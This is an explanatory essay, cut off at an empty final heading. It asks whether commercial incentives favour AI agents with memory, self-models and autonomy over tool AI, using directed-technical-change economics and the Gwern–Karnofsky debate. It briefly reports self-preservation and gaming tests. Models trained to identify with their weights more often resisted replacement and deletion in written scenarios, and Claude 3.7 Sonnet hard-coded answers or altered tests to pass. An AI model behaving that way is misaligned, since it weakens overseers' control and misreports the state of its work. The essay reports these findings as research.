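# Do market incentives favour AI with persistent self-models and open-ended agency?

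## The question and the three properties it concerns

Artificial intelligence (AI) products differ in how much they leave to their users. A tool does a bounded task on request and leaves the choice of goals and next steps to a person. An agent chooses and takes a series of actions towards a goal. Some agents now also carry information from one month to the next, keep a stable identity and begin work without a request. Market incentives are the commercial pressures, such as sales, costs and competition, that lead companies to build one kind of product rather than another.

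The question matters to AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, because a system gains autonomy only as people direct and oversee it less (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*). Researchers in the field have long argued over whether agents will outcompete tools, often with little evidence about markets. A one-sentence page by the research group AI Impacts, *How large are economic incentives for agentic AI over tool AI?*, states without support that "preference-seeking" systems are likely to be more commercially desirable in many cases. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, write that economists have mostly studied AI as a tool that firms bring into production, and regard the effect of competition on the kinds of agents that firms build as an important open question.

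### One request, three products

Suppose an analyst has to explain why her department went over budget last month. With an AI tool, she pastes the figures into a chat window and asks what caused the overspend. The tool lists probable causes and may draft a paragraph. She then checks the ledger, builds the slides and decides whom to tell.

With an agent, she states the result she needs. The software opens the accounting system, matches invoices to budget lines, makes a spreadsheet and slides, asks for her approval before it emails anyone, and then stops.

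An always-on agent still has last month's report and a note that the user's manager found it too long. When the accounts close, the agent starts the analysis without being asked and sends the user a shorter draft.

OpenAI sells something close to each version. In July 2026 it launched ChatGPT Work, an agent that can work on a project for hours. Its announcement, *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), suggests a month-end budget variance as a good first job. In September it added dots, which OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe as "always-on agents". The user gives a dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and sets what it may do alone. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, describes a demonstration in which a dot detects that its user is working through dinner, checks the calendar, suggests two deliveries with prices and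 waits for approval before ordering. Such products aim to address a limitation that the OpenAI executive Simo had described earlier in *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, that "most agents still need to be told what to do."

The distinction between the agent and the always-on agent is not sharp. ChatGPT Work can already run scheduled tasks triggered by events, such as updating a presentation when feedback arrives by email. The analyst could get much of the always-on service from an ordinary agent on a schedule, while still choosing when it acted.

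An always-on agent stores more than a chatbot, takes more steps and starts work without being prompted. A firm that buys one may want only the stored context and merely tolerate the unprompted drafts. Sales of the agent don't show which feature the firm valued, so each feature needs a separate definition.

### Memory, self-models and agency

Persistent memory is information that a system carries from one session to the next, whether about the user, the work or itself. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) separates factual memory, such as a user's preferences, from experiential memory, which is what an agent has learned from its past failures and successes. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) likens experiential memory to a logbook. An entry might record that a trading strategy lost money or that a standard grip failed on a wet mug.

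An AI system can store a great deal about its user and almost nothing about itself. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which describes how ChatGPT's memory works, lists three aims: carrying useful context forward, following the user's preferences and staying current as time passes. Its examples are a photographer's camera housing, a vegetarian diet, and a trip to Singapore that is reworded in the past tense once it is over. These notes all concern the user, and they could accumulate for years without recording which tasks ChatGPT tends to get wrong. Developers can also store information about the system itself. *Synergy* (2026), a design for a general-purpose agent, has separate types of memory for self, user and relationship, among others.

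Self-monitoring is tracking one's own progress, errors, uncertainty and permissions while working. An agent halfway through the budget job has to notice when an invoice is missing, a total needs checking or the job is done. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) relates this to what psychologists call metacognition, a loop in which a system assesses its own processing (monitoring) and uses the assessment to decide what to do next (control). However, *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) finds no consensus on what the word means for large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, and much of the literature applies it to any model that reviews and revises its output.

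Answering correctly and recognising when an answer is correct are different skills. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), a benchmark for the second skill, argues that a model that gets fewer answers right but flags its errors accurately is often more useful than one that gets more right but doesn't. General ability does not guarantee this skill. In tests on 10 models and 5 datasets, *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) reports that models' stated confidence was essentially unrelated to their accuracy before special training. Training substantially improved the models' ability to track their accuracy, but that ability did not extend beyond the training questions and similar ones. A company that wants reliable self-monitoring therefore has to pay for this training, and may have to pay for more when the work changes.

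A persistent self-model is a system's lasting representation of its own abilities, limits, history and identity, which it uses to guide action. It differs from self-monitoring in how long it lasts. For example, an agent can catch its own mistake in a formula but have no record hours later that it is prone to such mistakes.

Open-ended agency means acting over long periods on broad goals, with the system itself choosing subgoals and when to act. It is a matter of degree, and ordinary agents have less of it. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026), for example, describes an agent that receives a task and uses a language model to determine which actions to take, in what order and how many. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade autonomy and goal complexity separately. Their autonomy scale runs from a system that acts only as its principal dictates to one that needs no oversight at all. Their goal scale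 runs from no goals, through splitting a complex goal into subgoals, to generating new goal structures without bound. Two scales are needed because a system can have wide autonomy without choosing its own goals, as when a driverless taxi drives itself to a destination it did not choose. An always-on agent that works within a goal and permissions set by its user goes some way towards open-ended agency but falls well short of its highest degree.

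A system can have some of these capacities without the others. A chatbot that keeps a long file on its user has persistent memory, but it may answer one question and stop. A model that attaches a well-founded confidence score to each answer monitors itself, even if it remembers nothing from earlier conversations. A chatbot can have a lasting self-model without long-term memory or any power to act if its developer trains a description of the chatbot into the model.

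Open-ended agency is the hardest of the three properties to find without the others, because long work on a broad goal usually requires notes on what has happened so far. But those notes can be solely about the work. For example, software that restocks a warehouse for a year, setting its own subgoals, needs no description of itself, and it hardly needs memory if it checks the shelves each morning.

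In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) similarly list memory, metacognition and the executive functions behind goal-directed behaviour as separate faculties, each with its own tests. They add that the faculties interact and build on one another. Demand for one property may therefore lead developers to build another that it depends on, even if no buyer asks for it.

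### Three meanings of "self-model"

People use "self-model" for at least three things, and the evidence for each is different.

The simplest of the three properties is a record that an AI system keeps of its own abilities and errors. A coding agent might record in a file that its last two database changes failed and that it should run a full test before the next one. Anyone with access can compare the file with the agent's results and measure whether the agent does better with it than without it.

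Another meaning is a stable identity, with the same name, commitments, goals and manner in every session. Older software agents had this almost by construction. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) explains that they kept beliefs, desires and intentions in lasting stores and consulted them together before acting. For an agent that runs on a language model, the developer may have to rebuild the identity each session. *Measuring What Persists* (2026) describes one such agent, Ada, which runs on a version of Anthropic's Claude with no memory of its own between sessions. Ada's identity comes from a document called the Card, which contains a fixed identity statement, a set of values and six sample replies from real conversations. The surrounding software inserts the Card into every session, along with relevant notes from earlier ones. The underlying model stays unchanged,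 so the developer could move Ada to a different one.

Researchers can test how well such an identity persists. One procedure in *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) has an agent summarise its identity and goal, resets it, asks again, and compares the answers, once with retrieved notes and once without. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) argues that current agents tend to lack memory bound to a self-structure over long sessions, and consistent commitments depend on such memory.

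What a model identifies with also affects its behaviour. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) ask whether a model's "I" refers to its weights (the numbers that training sets), the process now running, its family of models, its goal or its preferences. They trained five open models on each answer, using 1,200 short exchanges per answer and filtering out every statement of preference or intention. Models trained to identify with their weights rejected a proposal to replace and delete those weights 45 percentage points more often than models without this training. But when an identical copy would carry on, they approved a shutdown 74% of the time, compared with 47% for models without the training. The models made these choices in written scenarios, not in a live system. Still, a company that replaces its models every few months has a commercial reason to care which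 identity it trains into them.

The remaining meaning is felt selfhood, which a system has if there is something it is like to be that system. Psychologists include feelings in human metacognition, such as the feeling of knowing an answer, but Liu and colleagues list this "metacognitive experience" separately from knowledge of one's abilities and from regulation of one's work. Hao and Ho likewise measure the effects of self-descriptions without taking a side on whether models experience anything.

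A market for AI with working records or a stable identity does not show that the AI has any experience of being a self. Buyers pay for fewer errors or a consistent colleague, and they get the same service whether or not the system feels anything. Companies can also sell the appearance of a self at little cost. Keverenge reports that OpenAI presents dots as colourful, fuzzy characters that users can name, but a name and a face are not evidence of an inner life, or even of a record of past mistakes.

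### Private profit and social value

A market incentive here means anything that makes a design more profitable for the firm that builds or adopts it. The most obvious incentive is revenue from buyers, but cost savings matter too. An employer may adopt an agent because it does the month-end accounts for less than the staff time now costs. Fear of rivals can prompt a company to act before revenue does. OpenAI unveiled dots weeks after Meta launched a similar agent, Muse, and less than a day after delaying a new model over safety concerns, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). Investors' expectations are also an incentive, since a company can raise money on products that few people use yet. The software firm Salesforce's goal of one billion agents by the end of 2025, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel cite as an example, reflected ambition rather than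 demand.

Costs reduce this incentive. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Ortiz (2026) in *Dots opens up* that the company first limited dots to Pro subscribers partly because they need so much computing. It opened them to the cheaper Plus plan in December, after efficiency gains. A firm's incentive is the gain left after it pays for computing, checking and mistakes.

What markets favour can differ from what is good for society. A firm's profit leaves out harm to people who are neither its customers nor its owners, as well as benefits nobody pays for. In a pricing example from Hadfield and Koh, a company could sell shops agents that succeed in holding prices above the competitive level. The company and the shops would gain, but shoppers would pay more. In their bargaining example, even the agents' buyers are harmed. Each side does better with an agent that is less desperate to reach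 a deal, but if both sides choose such agents, the deals may collapse and the gains from trade disappear.

The same gap exists for autonomy. Greater autonomy saves human effort, so buyers have a reason to pay for it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel nonetheless reject full autonomy as a goal unless there are strict limits on what the system can do, because the principal loses control. Saying that the market favours a property is therefore a prediction about what firms will build, not a reason to want that property.

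### What would count as evidence

The answer could differ between properties. The market might reward memory about users but not self-models, or long tasks but not self-chosen goals. Four kinds of evidence bear on the question.

The products firms build show where they expect profit. If firms keep adding memory about customers but do little to develop the system's record of itself, that suggests demand for memory and little demand for self-models. Spending on self-monitoring and on tests of stable identity would suggest demand for self-models. Announcements alone are weak evidence, because firms can make them with little investment.

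Buyers' spending is stronger evidence if what they buy is priced separately. OpenAI did not count use of dots against eligible users' plan allowances for the first month, and later gave dots to Plus subscribers at no extra cost. Heavy use under those conditions would show interest but not willingness to pay. Renewals at full price would be more informative, as would buyers' choices between two agents that differed only in memory or only in initiative.

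The amount of freedom users give an agent helps distinguish demand for finished work from demand for open-ended agency. Users of dots can require approval for particular actions or block them, and must always do sensitive tasks, such as changing a password, themselves. If users loosen the rules they control as they gain experience, they want the agent to decide more. If they keep delegating long jobs but still require approval, the market is rewarding capable agents that stay under close user control. Default settings make this evidence harder to interpret, since many users never change them.

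Firms' decisions to keep or withdraw a feature after it causes trouble help show whether demand for it outweighs the cost of failure. A company whose agent sends a confidential file to the wrong person could delete the agent's stored memory, stop it from acting unprompted, or only add a confirmation step. Adding only the confirmation step would suggest that memory and unprompted action still earn the company more than they cost. If the company and its rivals remove a feature and don't bring it back, that is evidence that the feature was unprofitable, unless a court or regulator forced the removal.

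## How economists explain the direction of invention

An engineer who spends a year making agents more reliable cannot spend that year making tools easier to use. Economists have a theory of how profit influences such choices, which began with the question of why so many factory inventions saved labour rather than machinery or materials.

### Hicks, Salter and Kennedy

The British economist John Hicks argued in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that a change in the relative prices of inputs encourages inventions that economise on "a factor which has become relatively expensive". A factor is an input to production, such as labour or capital. If wages rise faster than the price of machines, inventors look for ways to use fewer workers. Economists call this idea induced innovation. Hicks also applied it to European history, as Daron Acemoglu notes in *Factor Prices and Technical Change* (2001). Europe's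 capital had grown faster than its workforce for centuries, which gave inventors a lasting reason to save labour.

Hicks left it unclear whether he was describing invention or the substitution of one input for another. If wages rise and a farmer replaces hired hands with a harvesting machine that dealers already sell, the farmer has substituted a machine for labour without anyone inventing anything. Thirtle and Ruttan (1986), in *The Role of Demand and Supply in the Generation and Diffusion of Technical Change*, trace much of the later confusion about induced innovation to this ambiguity.

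Salter, another economist, raised a more damaging objection in 1960. A firm in a competitive market buys each input until the last dollar spent on it brings in a dollar of output. All inputs are then equally expensive relative to what they produce, so the firm has no reason to focus on saving labour. Salter wrote that "any advance that reduces total cost is welcome", whichever input it saves. An office gains as much from saving $100 on software as from saving $100 of an analyst's time.

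Kennedy (1964), in *Induced Bias in Innovation and the Theory of Distribution*, gave the choice a mathematical form that helps to answer Salter. Kennedy's firms face an innovation possibility frontier, a curve that shows how fast they can raise the productivity of labour for each rate at which they raise the productivity of capital. Faster progress on one means slower progress on the other. If labour's share of costs is s, and the two productivities grow at rates g_L and g_K, the firm's costs fall at the rate

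s × g_L + (1 − s) × g_K.

The firm picks the point on the curve where this sum is largest. If the curve is a quarter circle, the best ratio of g_L to g_K is s/(1 − s). A firm whose labour makes up 60% of its costs therefore improves labour's productivity 1.5 times as fast as capital's. At 80%, the ratio rises to 4.

Salter's point holds for a dollar saved, but a research project usually saves a percentage of an input, which is worth more when firms spend more on that input. The economist Hans Binswanger later worked this out for firms that plan ahead. As Thirtle and Ruttan summarise his results, firms do more research to save an input when they expect its total cost over time to rise, and less when that research becomes more expensive or less productive. A rise in wages therefore steers invention towards saving labour only if the wage bill rises too, and the bill may fall if firms can easily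 replace workers with existing machines.

The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily firms can make that replacement. If σ is 2, a 1% fall in the relative price of an input leads firms to use 2% more of it relative to the other. Drandakis and Phelps, who extended Kennedy's model in 1965, found that the shares of labour and capital in an economy stabilise only if σ is below 1. If σ is above 1, research that makes labour more productive also raises labour's share of costs, which attracts more research of the same kind.

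In Kennedy's approach, nobody earns a living from inventing, and firms cut current costs as fast as they can. Acemoglu explains that economists in the 1960s lacked the tools to model professional inventors. When firms choose their technology as well as their inputs, doubling both more than doubles output, and the standard model of perfect competition no longer works. Later economists avoided this problem by assuming that each inventor has a monopoly on the invention.

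### A model with profit-seeking researchers

*Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) uses those monopolies to rebuild the theory. Its model economy has two inputs, labour (L) and a second input (Z), which can be skilled labour, capital or something else. Each input makes its own product with its own range of machines, N_L for L and N_Z for Z. A wider range makes the input more productive.

Anyone who invents a machine rents it to all the producers who can use it. Those producers rent more when their product sells for more, and also when they employ more of the input that the machine works with. The inventor's profit on each side is

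π_L = β × p_L^(1/β) × L and π_Z = β × p_Z^(1/β) × Z,

where p_L and p_Z are the prices of the two products and β is a constant between 0 and 1. Dividing one by the other gives the relative profit from inventing for Z:

π_Z/π_L = (p_Z/p_L)^(1/β) × (Z/L).

Z/L is the market-size effect. A machine that works with an abundant input has more customers. The term with the prices is the price effect. A machine that helps to make a scarce product earns more because the product sells for more.

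An increase in Z moves the two terms in opposite directions. It enlarges the market for Z machines, but it also makes the Z product more plentiful and so cheaper. The size of the price fall depends on how easily one input can replace the other. Once prices have adjusted so that supply equals demand, relative profit is proportional to

(N_Z/N_L)^(−1/σ) × (Z/L)^((σ−1)/σ).

The first factor in this expression shrinks as researchers invent more Z machines, because every new machine makes the Z product cheaper still. Researchers keep moving to the more profitable side until a dollar of research earns the same on both. If the cost of an invention stays constant on each side, they stop when

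N_Z/N_L is proportional to (Z/L)^(σ−1).

When σ is above 1, the market-size effect is stronger and researchers favour the abundant input. When σ is below 1, the price effect is stronger and they favour the scarce one. The two effects cancel when σ is exactly 1.

### Computing power and human attention

The same formula can describe a choice between agents and tools. Let Z be computing power and L be skilled human attention. Agents are the technology that uses Z, and tools are the technology that uses L. One product is work that agents do on their own, such as a budget report. The other is work that people do with AI tools, such as a budget report that an analyst writes with a chatbot's help.

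Suppose computing power quadruples while the amount of skilled attention stays the same. The formulas give these changes for agents relative to tools:

| Change for agents relative to tools | σ = 2 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-size effect on profit | × 4 | × 4 | × 4 |
| Price effect on profit | × 1/2 | × 1/4 | × 1/16 |
| Profit before researchers respond | × 2 | × 1 | × 1/4 |
| Technology in the long run (N_Z/N_L) | × 4 | × 1 | × 1/2 |

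In the long run, research spending changes in the same proportion as the technology, so relative spending on agents rises fourfold when σ is 2 and halves when σ is 0.5.

A σ of 2 would fit an office that accepts an agent's report in place of an analyst's. As computing grows, agents' work then gets only somewhat cheaper, and the larger market matters more than the lower price. A σ of 0.5 would fit an office where an analyst has to decide which reports to trust and what to do about them. Extra computing then produces reports that nobody has time to use. Because the analyst's attention limits how much gets done, software that helps the analyst get through more work becomes the better investment.

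More computing therefore need not lead to more agents, and heavy spending on computing would not show that researchers were favouring agents over tools. Acemoglu shows that when an input becomes more abundant, the resulting inventions raise demand for it relative to the other input. This holds even when σ is below 1 and researchers turn to tools. With σ at 0.5 and no new technology, quadrupling computing power would cut its price relative to attention to a sixteenth of its original level. Once researchers have improved the tools, the relative price falls only to an eighth, because people who work faster can use more computing.

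### What the mapping leaves out

The formula takes the amounts of Z and L as given, but companies produce computing power for profit. If agents sell well, chip makers and data-centre operators expand, and Z rises. The ratio Z/L therefore influences investment in agents and is also partly a result of earlier investment in them.

A bigger difficulty is that agents and tools often run on the same base model, the large trained model from which a company builds several products. In Acemoglu's theory, researchers choose between two separate kinds of machine, but an AI company that trains a better base model may improve its chatbot and its agent at once. The theory therefore applies best to what the company adds afterwards, such as memory, permission controls, user interfaces and training on long tasks.

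Agents also take up human attention. *The Directions of Technical Change* (Koren, Bárány and Wohak, 2026) models AI that workers must spend their own time supervising, so that adopting it resembles hiring a co-worker. An agent that needs constant supervision is, in economic terms, closer to a tool.

Computing power and skilled attention both vary in kind. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the computing that runs automated researchers, which could replace human ones, from the computing that runs their experiments, which could make human researchers more valuable. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) describes a model by Ide and Talamàs in which computing power can run either autonomous co-workers or "co-pilots" that assist a person. The co-workers mainly benefit the most knowledgeable people, and the co-pilots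 benefit the least knowledgeable. Demand for agents and tools may therefore come from different buyers.

### Path dependence and distorted invention

Past work in a field often makes further work in it cheaper. Acemoglu (2023), in *Distorted Innovation*, measures this path dependence with a number δ, which is 0 when a lead in one technology gives no advantage in improving it further. The long-run ratio N_Z/N_L is then proportional to

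(Z/L)^((σ−1)/(1−δσ)).

With σ at 2 and δ at 0.25, a quadrupling of Z/L raises the ratio of agent technology to tool technology 16-fold instead of fourfold. If δ is greater than 1/σ, which is 0.5 when σ is 2, no mix of the two is stable, and almost any lead grows until researchers work on only one of them. A few years of heavy investment in agents could then lead researchers to work only on agents, even if tools would have served buyers equally well.

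It is hard to say how large δ is for AI. A company that has built practice environments for agents and collected records of their failures can improve its next agent more cheaply, and little of that work helps a chatbot, which raises δ. But when agents and chatbots share a base model, improvements to that model help both, which lowers δ.

Acemoglu also uses the model to ask when the market's choice of technology differs from the best one for society. One cause is a difference in markups, the percentages by which sellers' prices exceed their costs. High markups attract researchers, but part of the profit is money taken from buyers rather than extra value created. If agents sell at a 50% markup and tools at 25%, with σ at 2 and no path dependence, the socially best ratio of agents to tools is only 36% of the market's ratio. With σ at 0.5, it is 77%, because researchers respond less to the difference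 in profit.

Externalities, which are costs or benefits to people outside the sale, have a similar effect. If agents harmed outsiders by a tenth of what they added to output, and tools did no harm, the best ratio would fall by another 19% when σ is 2. Acemoglu estimates that distortions can be substantial in industrial automation, health care and energy, though he calls his figures for markups and externalities rough.

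He discusses other distortions that are harder to measure. Researchers may prefer work that brings prestige, such as matching human performance, over work that helps people do their jobs. Firms may also fail to coordinate on a better technology when each firm's best choice depends on what the others do.

Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, model a coordination failure of this kind among local service firms such as law offices and design studios. An automated firm pays for AI as it uses it, so its costs fall when orders do. A firm that combines AI with a full team earns more from each extra customer, but it has to meet its payroll in slow months too. Its advantage over the automated firm is

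κ × M − P,

where M is the size of the local market, κ is the extra profit that the team earns per unit of that market, and P is the extra payroll. Suppose κ is 0.1 and P is 10. In a market of 120 the full team adds 2 to profit, and in a market of 80 it loses 2. Workers spend part of their wages locally. If most firms keep their teams, the market can stay at 120, where teams pay for themselves. If most firms automate, it may shrink to 80, where automation is the better choice. The same AI can lead to either outcome.

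Wages also fall when firms automate, which makes it cheaper to hire a team again, but Banerjee and Wang show that either keeping teams or automating can still persist as an outcome. In their main numerical illustration, firms keep their teams when AI has low or medium autonomy. Either outcome is possible at high autonomy, and only automation is possible at still higher levels. Under some conditions every firm would earn more if all of them kept their teams, so widespread adoption of autonomous AI would not prove that it had made its buyers richer. The result depends on the assumption that people add more profit per customer than automation does, which may be true of a law office but not of a service that customers choose mainly on price.

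### Would firms neglect AI that extends workers' skills?

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) argue in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* that the market already invests too little in "pro-worker" AI, which they define as AI that makes human skills and expertise more valuable. They compare two imaginary products for aircraft maintenance. One directs an untrained person through each repair, so the airline no longer needs certified mechanics. The other helps a trained mechanic interpret data, choose tests and practise on realistic cases.

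This distinction partly overlaps with the one between agents and tools, because agents are well suited to replacing a worker's steps and tools usually leave the judgement to the worker. But the product that directs untrained workers might never act on its own, while the one that helps mechanics also completes their paperwork.

Acemoglu and colleagues see a technical advantage in AI that works with people. Software that replaces a person has to be nearly flawless, since nobody may be there to catch a mistake, but an expert can benefit from software that is often wrong. The expert still makes the decision, as a doctor using a stethoscope still makes the diagnosis. If that is correct, firms should be eager to buy software that helps experts, though the paper gives several reasons why they might not be.

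Some of these concern the firms that buy AI. Workers with rare knowledge can often earn more than they could elsewhere, and economists call the extra pay a rent. Suppose a product brings in $100, of which the workers receive $60 and the owners $40. Automation that makes the workers easy to replace might reduce the total to $95 and the workers' share to $45, so the owners gain $10 even though the firm produces less. Managers in dispute with a union have a similar reason to reduce their dependence on its members. The paper cites evidence that firms target automation at tasks where workers earn high rents.

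Others concern the companies that build AI. Leading developers already know how to make automation software and sell it to large firms, so this is their easiest source of profit. Start-ups that build on their platforms face similar pressure. Acemoglu and colleagues also blame an ideology in computer science that treats artificial general intelligence, meaning machines that exceed all human abilities, as the highest goal. Workers can add to the problem if they are unwilling to learn the new skills that pro-worker AI requires.

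The evidence that firms are neglecting pro-worker AI is thin. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that no authoritative estimates exist, and they rely on anecdotes. They also allow that pro-worker AI may be less profitable or not yet feasible, in which case low investment would not be a market failure. In the working-paper version, they write only that the failures they identify "may lead to underinvestment".

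The economist Joshua Gans replies in *wtf is pro worker ai* that the definition of pro-worker AI contains a paradox. Expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, so AI that gives more people an ability may lower the earnings of those who already had it. Education does the same, and few people would call universal schooling anti-worker. Gans adds that nobody can reliably predict whether a given product will raise or lower the value of skills. In his view, a case for steering AI has to identify a cost that the market fails to price, such as pollution from fossil fuels. He thinks the paper he is answering does too little of this. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI: To Steer or Not To Steer* similarly argues that governments would have to foresee both how workers will use a technology and which later inventions it will make possible.

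Gans's objection to the definition is strong, and it weakens any plan to subsidise pro-worker AI as a category. It does less damage to the argument about rents, which rests on a specific gap between what owners gain and what the firm produces, and doesn't require anyone to sort products into pro-worker and anti-worker. That argument still lacks a measurement of the gap for AI. Its prediction about what firms will buy doesn't depend on whether governments can steer technology well. Where workers earn high rents, owners have an extra reason to prefer AI that replaces them, which is likely to favour agents over tools.

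### Predictions for memory, self-monitoring and agency

In this theory, firms develop a feature when it saves enough of an expensive input or lets them charge more. Memory, self-monitoring and agency save different inputs, so the predictions differ for each feature.

Memory about the user and the work saves the user's attention in both kinds of product. An analyst doesn't have to explain her manager's preferences to a chatbot again, and an agent with last month's notes needs fewer instructions. Firms therefore have a reason to build this kind of memory whether σ is above or below 1. Memory may also raise markups, because a supplier can charge more if customers would lose years of stored context by switching. The supplier may therefore invest more in memory than its benefits to customers justify.

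The case for a persistent self-model is narrower. A record of a coding agent's past mistakes saves attention and computing if it prevents later ones, but a stable identity alone saves little of either. Some buyers may still pay for a consistent character.

Self-monitoring saves people time on checking. If σ is low because people have to check everything, checking probably makes up a large part of the cost of attention, and Binswanger's results imply that research to reduce checking is especially valuable. This applies to tools as well as agents, since a tool that marks its doubtful answers shows users which ones to check. But the research may be expensive, because training in self-monitoring may not carry over to new kinds of work.

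Good self-monitoring could also change σ. If an office could trust an agent to report its own errors, it could more easily substitute computing for attention. Research meant to make tools more useful could therefore increase demand for agents.

The prediction for agency depends heavily on σ, and it is stronger for long tasks than for goals that the system chooses. Suppose the analyst spends six hours a month on her budget report, and asking an agent to write it takes her five minutes. An agent that writes the report on request saves her nearly six hours, minus the time she spends checking it. An agent that also decides when to start saves her only another five minutes. Unprompted action is worth more in jobs where a person would otherwise have to keep watch, such as looking out for intruders on a computer network, though even there the owner may want to set the goal.

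σ determines which of these predictions matters most, and existing estimates of it disagree. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) cites estimates of 0.5 to 0.7 for ordinary capital and labour in the United States, but notes that they do not measure AI. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates σ between computing and researchers' labour inside AI companies. Counting all research computing gives 2.58, while counting only experiments close to the scale of the leading models gives −0.10. The second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that neither input can replace the other.

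The two values of σ lead to opposite predictions. Acemoglu's formula implies that quadrupling computing relative to attention would raise relative effort on agents about ninefold if σ is 2.58, but cut it to a quarter if σ is zero. Both values come from AI research, and σ could be quite different in accounting or customer service.

The other unknowns are δ, the markups on agents and tools, the cost of improving each, and how fast computing power grows relative to skilled attention. This relative growth determines how strong the pressure is, but only σ determines whether that pressure favours agents or tools. If δ is also large, the technology that gets ahead early may keep its lead even after the conditions that favoured it change.

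## Arguments that agents will outcompete tools, and the replies

Writers on AI safety debated tools and agents before economists had estimated σ for AI. In the early 2010s Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that even very capable AI could remain a tool. His example was Google Maps, which calculates the best route and displays it, leaving the driver to follow it or ask for another. An agent would make the same calculation and then act on the result. Karnofsky thought that programmers could separate calculating from acting in almost any software, and that AI in "tool mode" would be extremely useful and much safer.

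In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent researcher Gwern replied that tools would lose to agents for two reasons. Agents would earn more because no person would slow them down at each step, and they would become more capable because they could choose their own data, computation and experiments.

### The cost of keeping a person in the loop

The economic claim rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If people account for a share h of the time a process takes, even infinitely fast software can speed up the process by a factor of at most 1/h. In Gwern's example, a person causes half the delay in a trading firm's decisions, so better software can at most double the speed of those decisions.

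The person also accounts for a larger share of the total time as the software gets faster. Suppose a job takes 60 minutes, of which the software takes 54 and a person takes 6. Removing the person saves a tenth of the time. If the software becomes ten times faster, the job takes 11.4 minutes, and removing the person saves more than half of that time.

People can lower quality too. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, the players mainly picked among moves the computer suggested. From about 2007, human mistakes, even slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games, and the work left for people was mostly preparing opening moves.

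Gwern adds that buyers want outcomes, and that advice is only a substitute for them. A driver wants to reach her destination without driving, and an investor wants money more than excellent tips. Gwern concedes that laws, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but predicts that buyers will prefer agents to tools unless the agents are considerably worse.

Trading and chess are favourable cases for this argument, because speed matters in both and the result is easy to score. But Gwern cites Knight Capital as an example of how a trading firm's losses can mount before anyone finds the fault, since no firm of its kind can keep many people in the loop and stay profitable. Trading firms let software act quickly, but they still choose its goals and decide in advance what it may buy and how much it may risk.

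Since Gwern wrote, companies have moved towards agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes this to user demand and investor excitement. It cites company statements from 2025 and measurements by the research organisation METR showing exponential growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. But the statements come from companies with agents to sell, and the measurements don't show what buyers will pay for.

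The products on sale fit part of Gwern's claim. Companies sell agents that work for hours, but users of dots can still require approval for particular actions. Amdahl's law helps explain why that combination can sell. If an agent works for six hours and then needs two minutes of a person's time, skipping the approval makes the job only about half a percent faster. Skipping it saves much more time if the request would otherwise sit unread overnight.

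### Choosing data, computation and experiments

Gwern considers the claim about capability more important. A learning system can choose which parts of an input to examine, how long to compute, which examples to train on, how to design its own network and which experiments to run.

A system can need far fewer examples if it chooses them itself. Suppose, as a toy problem, that it has to find the point on a line where one category gives way to another, to within a thousandth of the line's length. It needs roughly a thousand examples if they are drawn at random. If it picks them, it can test the middle of the remaining stretch each time and needs only ten, because ten halvings shrink the stretch 1,024-fold. Gwern cites theoretical results of this kind, in which the number of examples needed to reach an error of ε drops from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

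The essay's best-known real case is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go. It first learned to predict human players' moves, which is a tool's task. It then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself, partly because this let it explore positions that never appeared in the human games.

Gwern also offers a "trivial proof". An agent can turn itself into a tool by taking no action except answering, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help and plans far enough ahead to benefit from exploration.

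This proof compares the best possible systems without accounting for their price. Buyers choose between existing products, and the agent may use more computing power and may act when it should not. An accounting agent that can edit the ledger can do everything a read-only chatbot can, but it can also corrupt the ledger. Gwern acknowledges that systems with more choices are harder to build and can need much more computing power to train.

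The other difficulty is that the essay uses "agency" broadly. Its examples include attention, which lets a neural network give more weight to some parts of its input. A chatbot that uses attention and thinks longer about hard questions has made choices in Gwern's sense, but it still stops after answering. Evidence that such choices improve performance does little to show whether a system should choose its own goals or decide when to start work.

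The evidence since then is mixed. Language models gained much of their general ability by predicting fixed collections of text, without choosing any experiments. Developers then improved them with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. This fits Gwern's account better. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, two OpenAI researchers reported in July 2025 that they had used the company's latest agent to train a better version of itself.

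The supplement also argues that developers cannot simply choose to make tools, because training AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven. One of its examples is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that sometimes passed programming tests by hard-coding the expected answers or changing the tests. This showed some initiative, but customers who wanted working code had no reason to pay for it, so training can produce behaviour that customers do not want.

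### Services instead of open-ended agents

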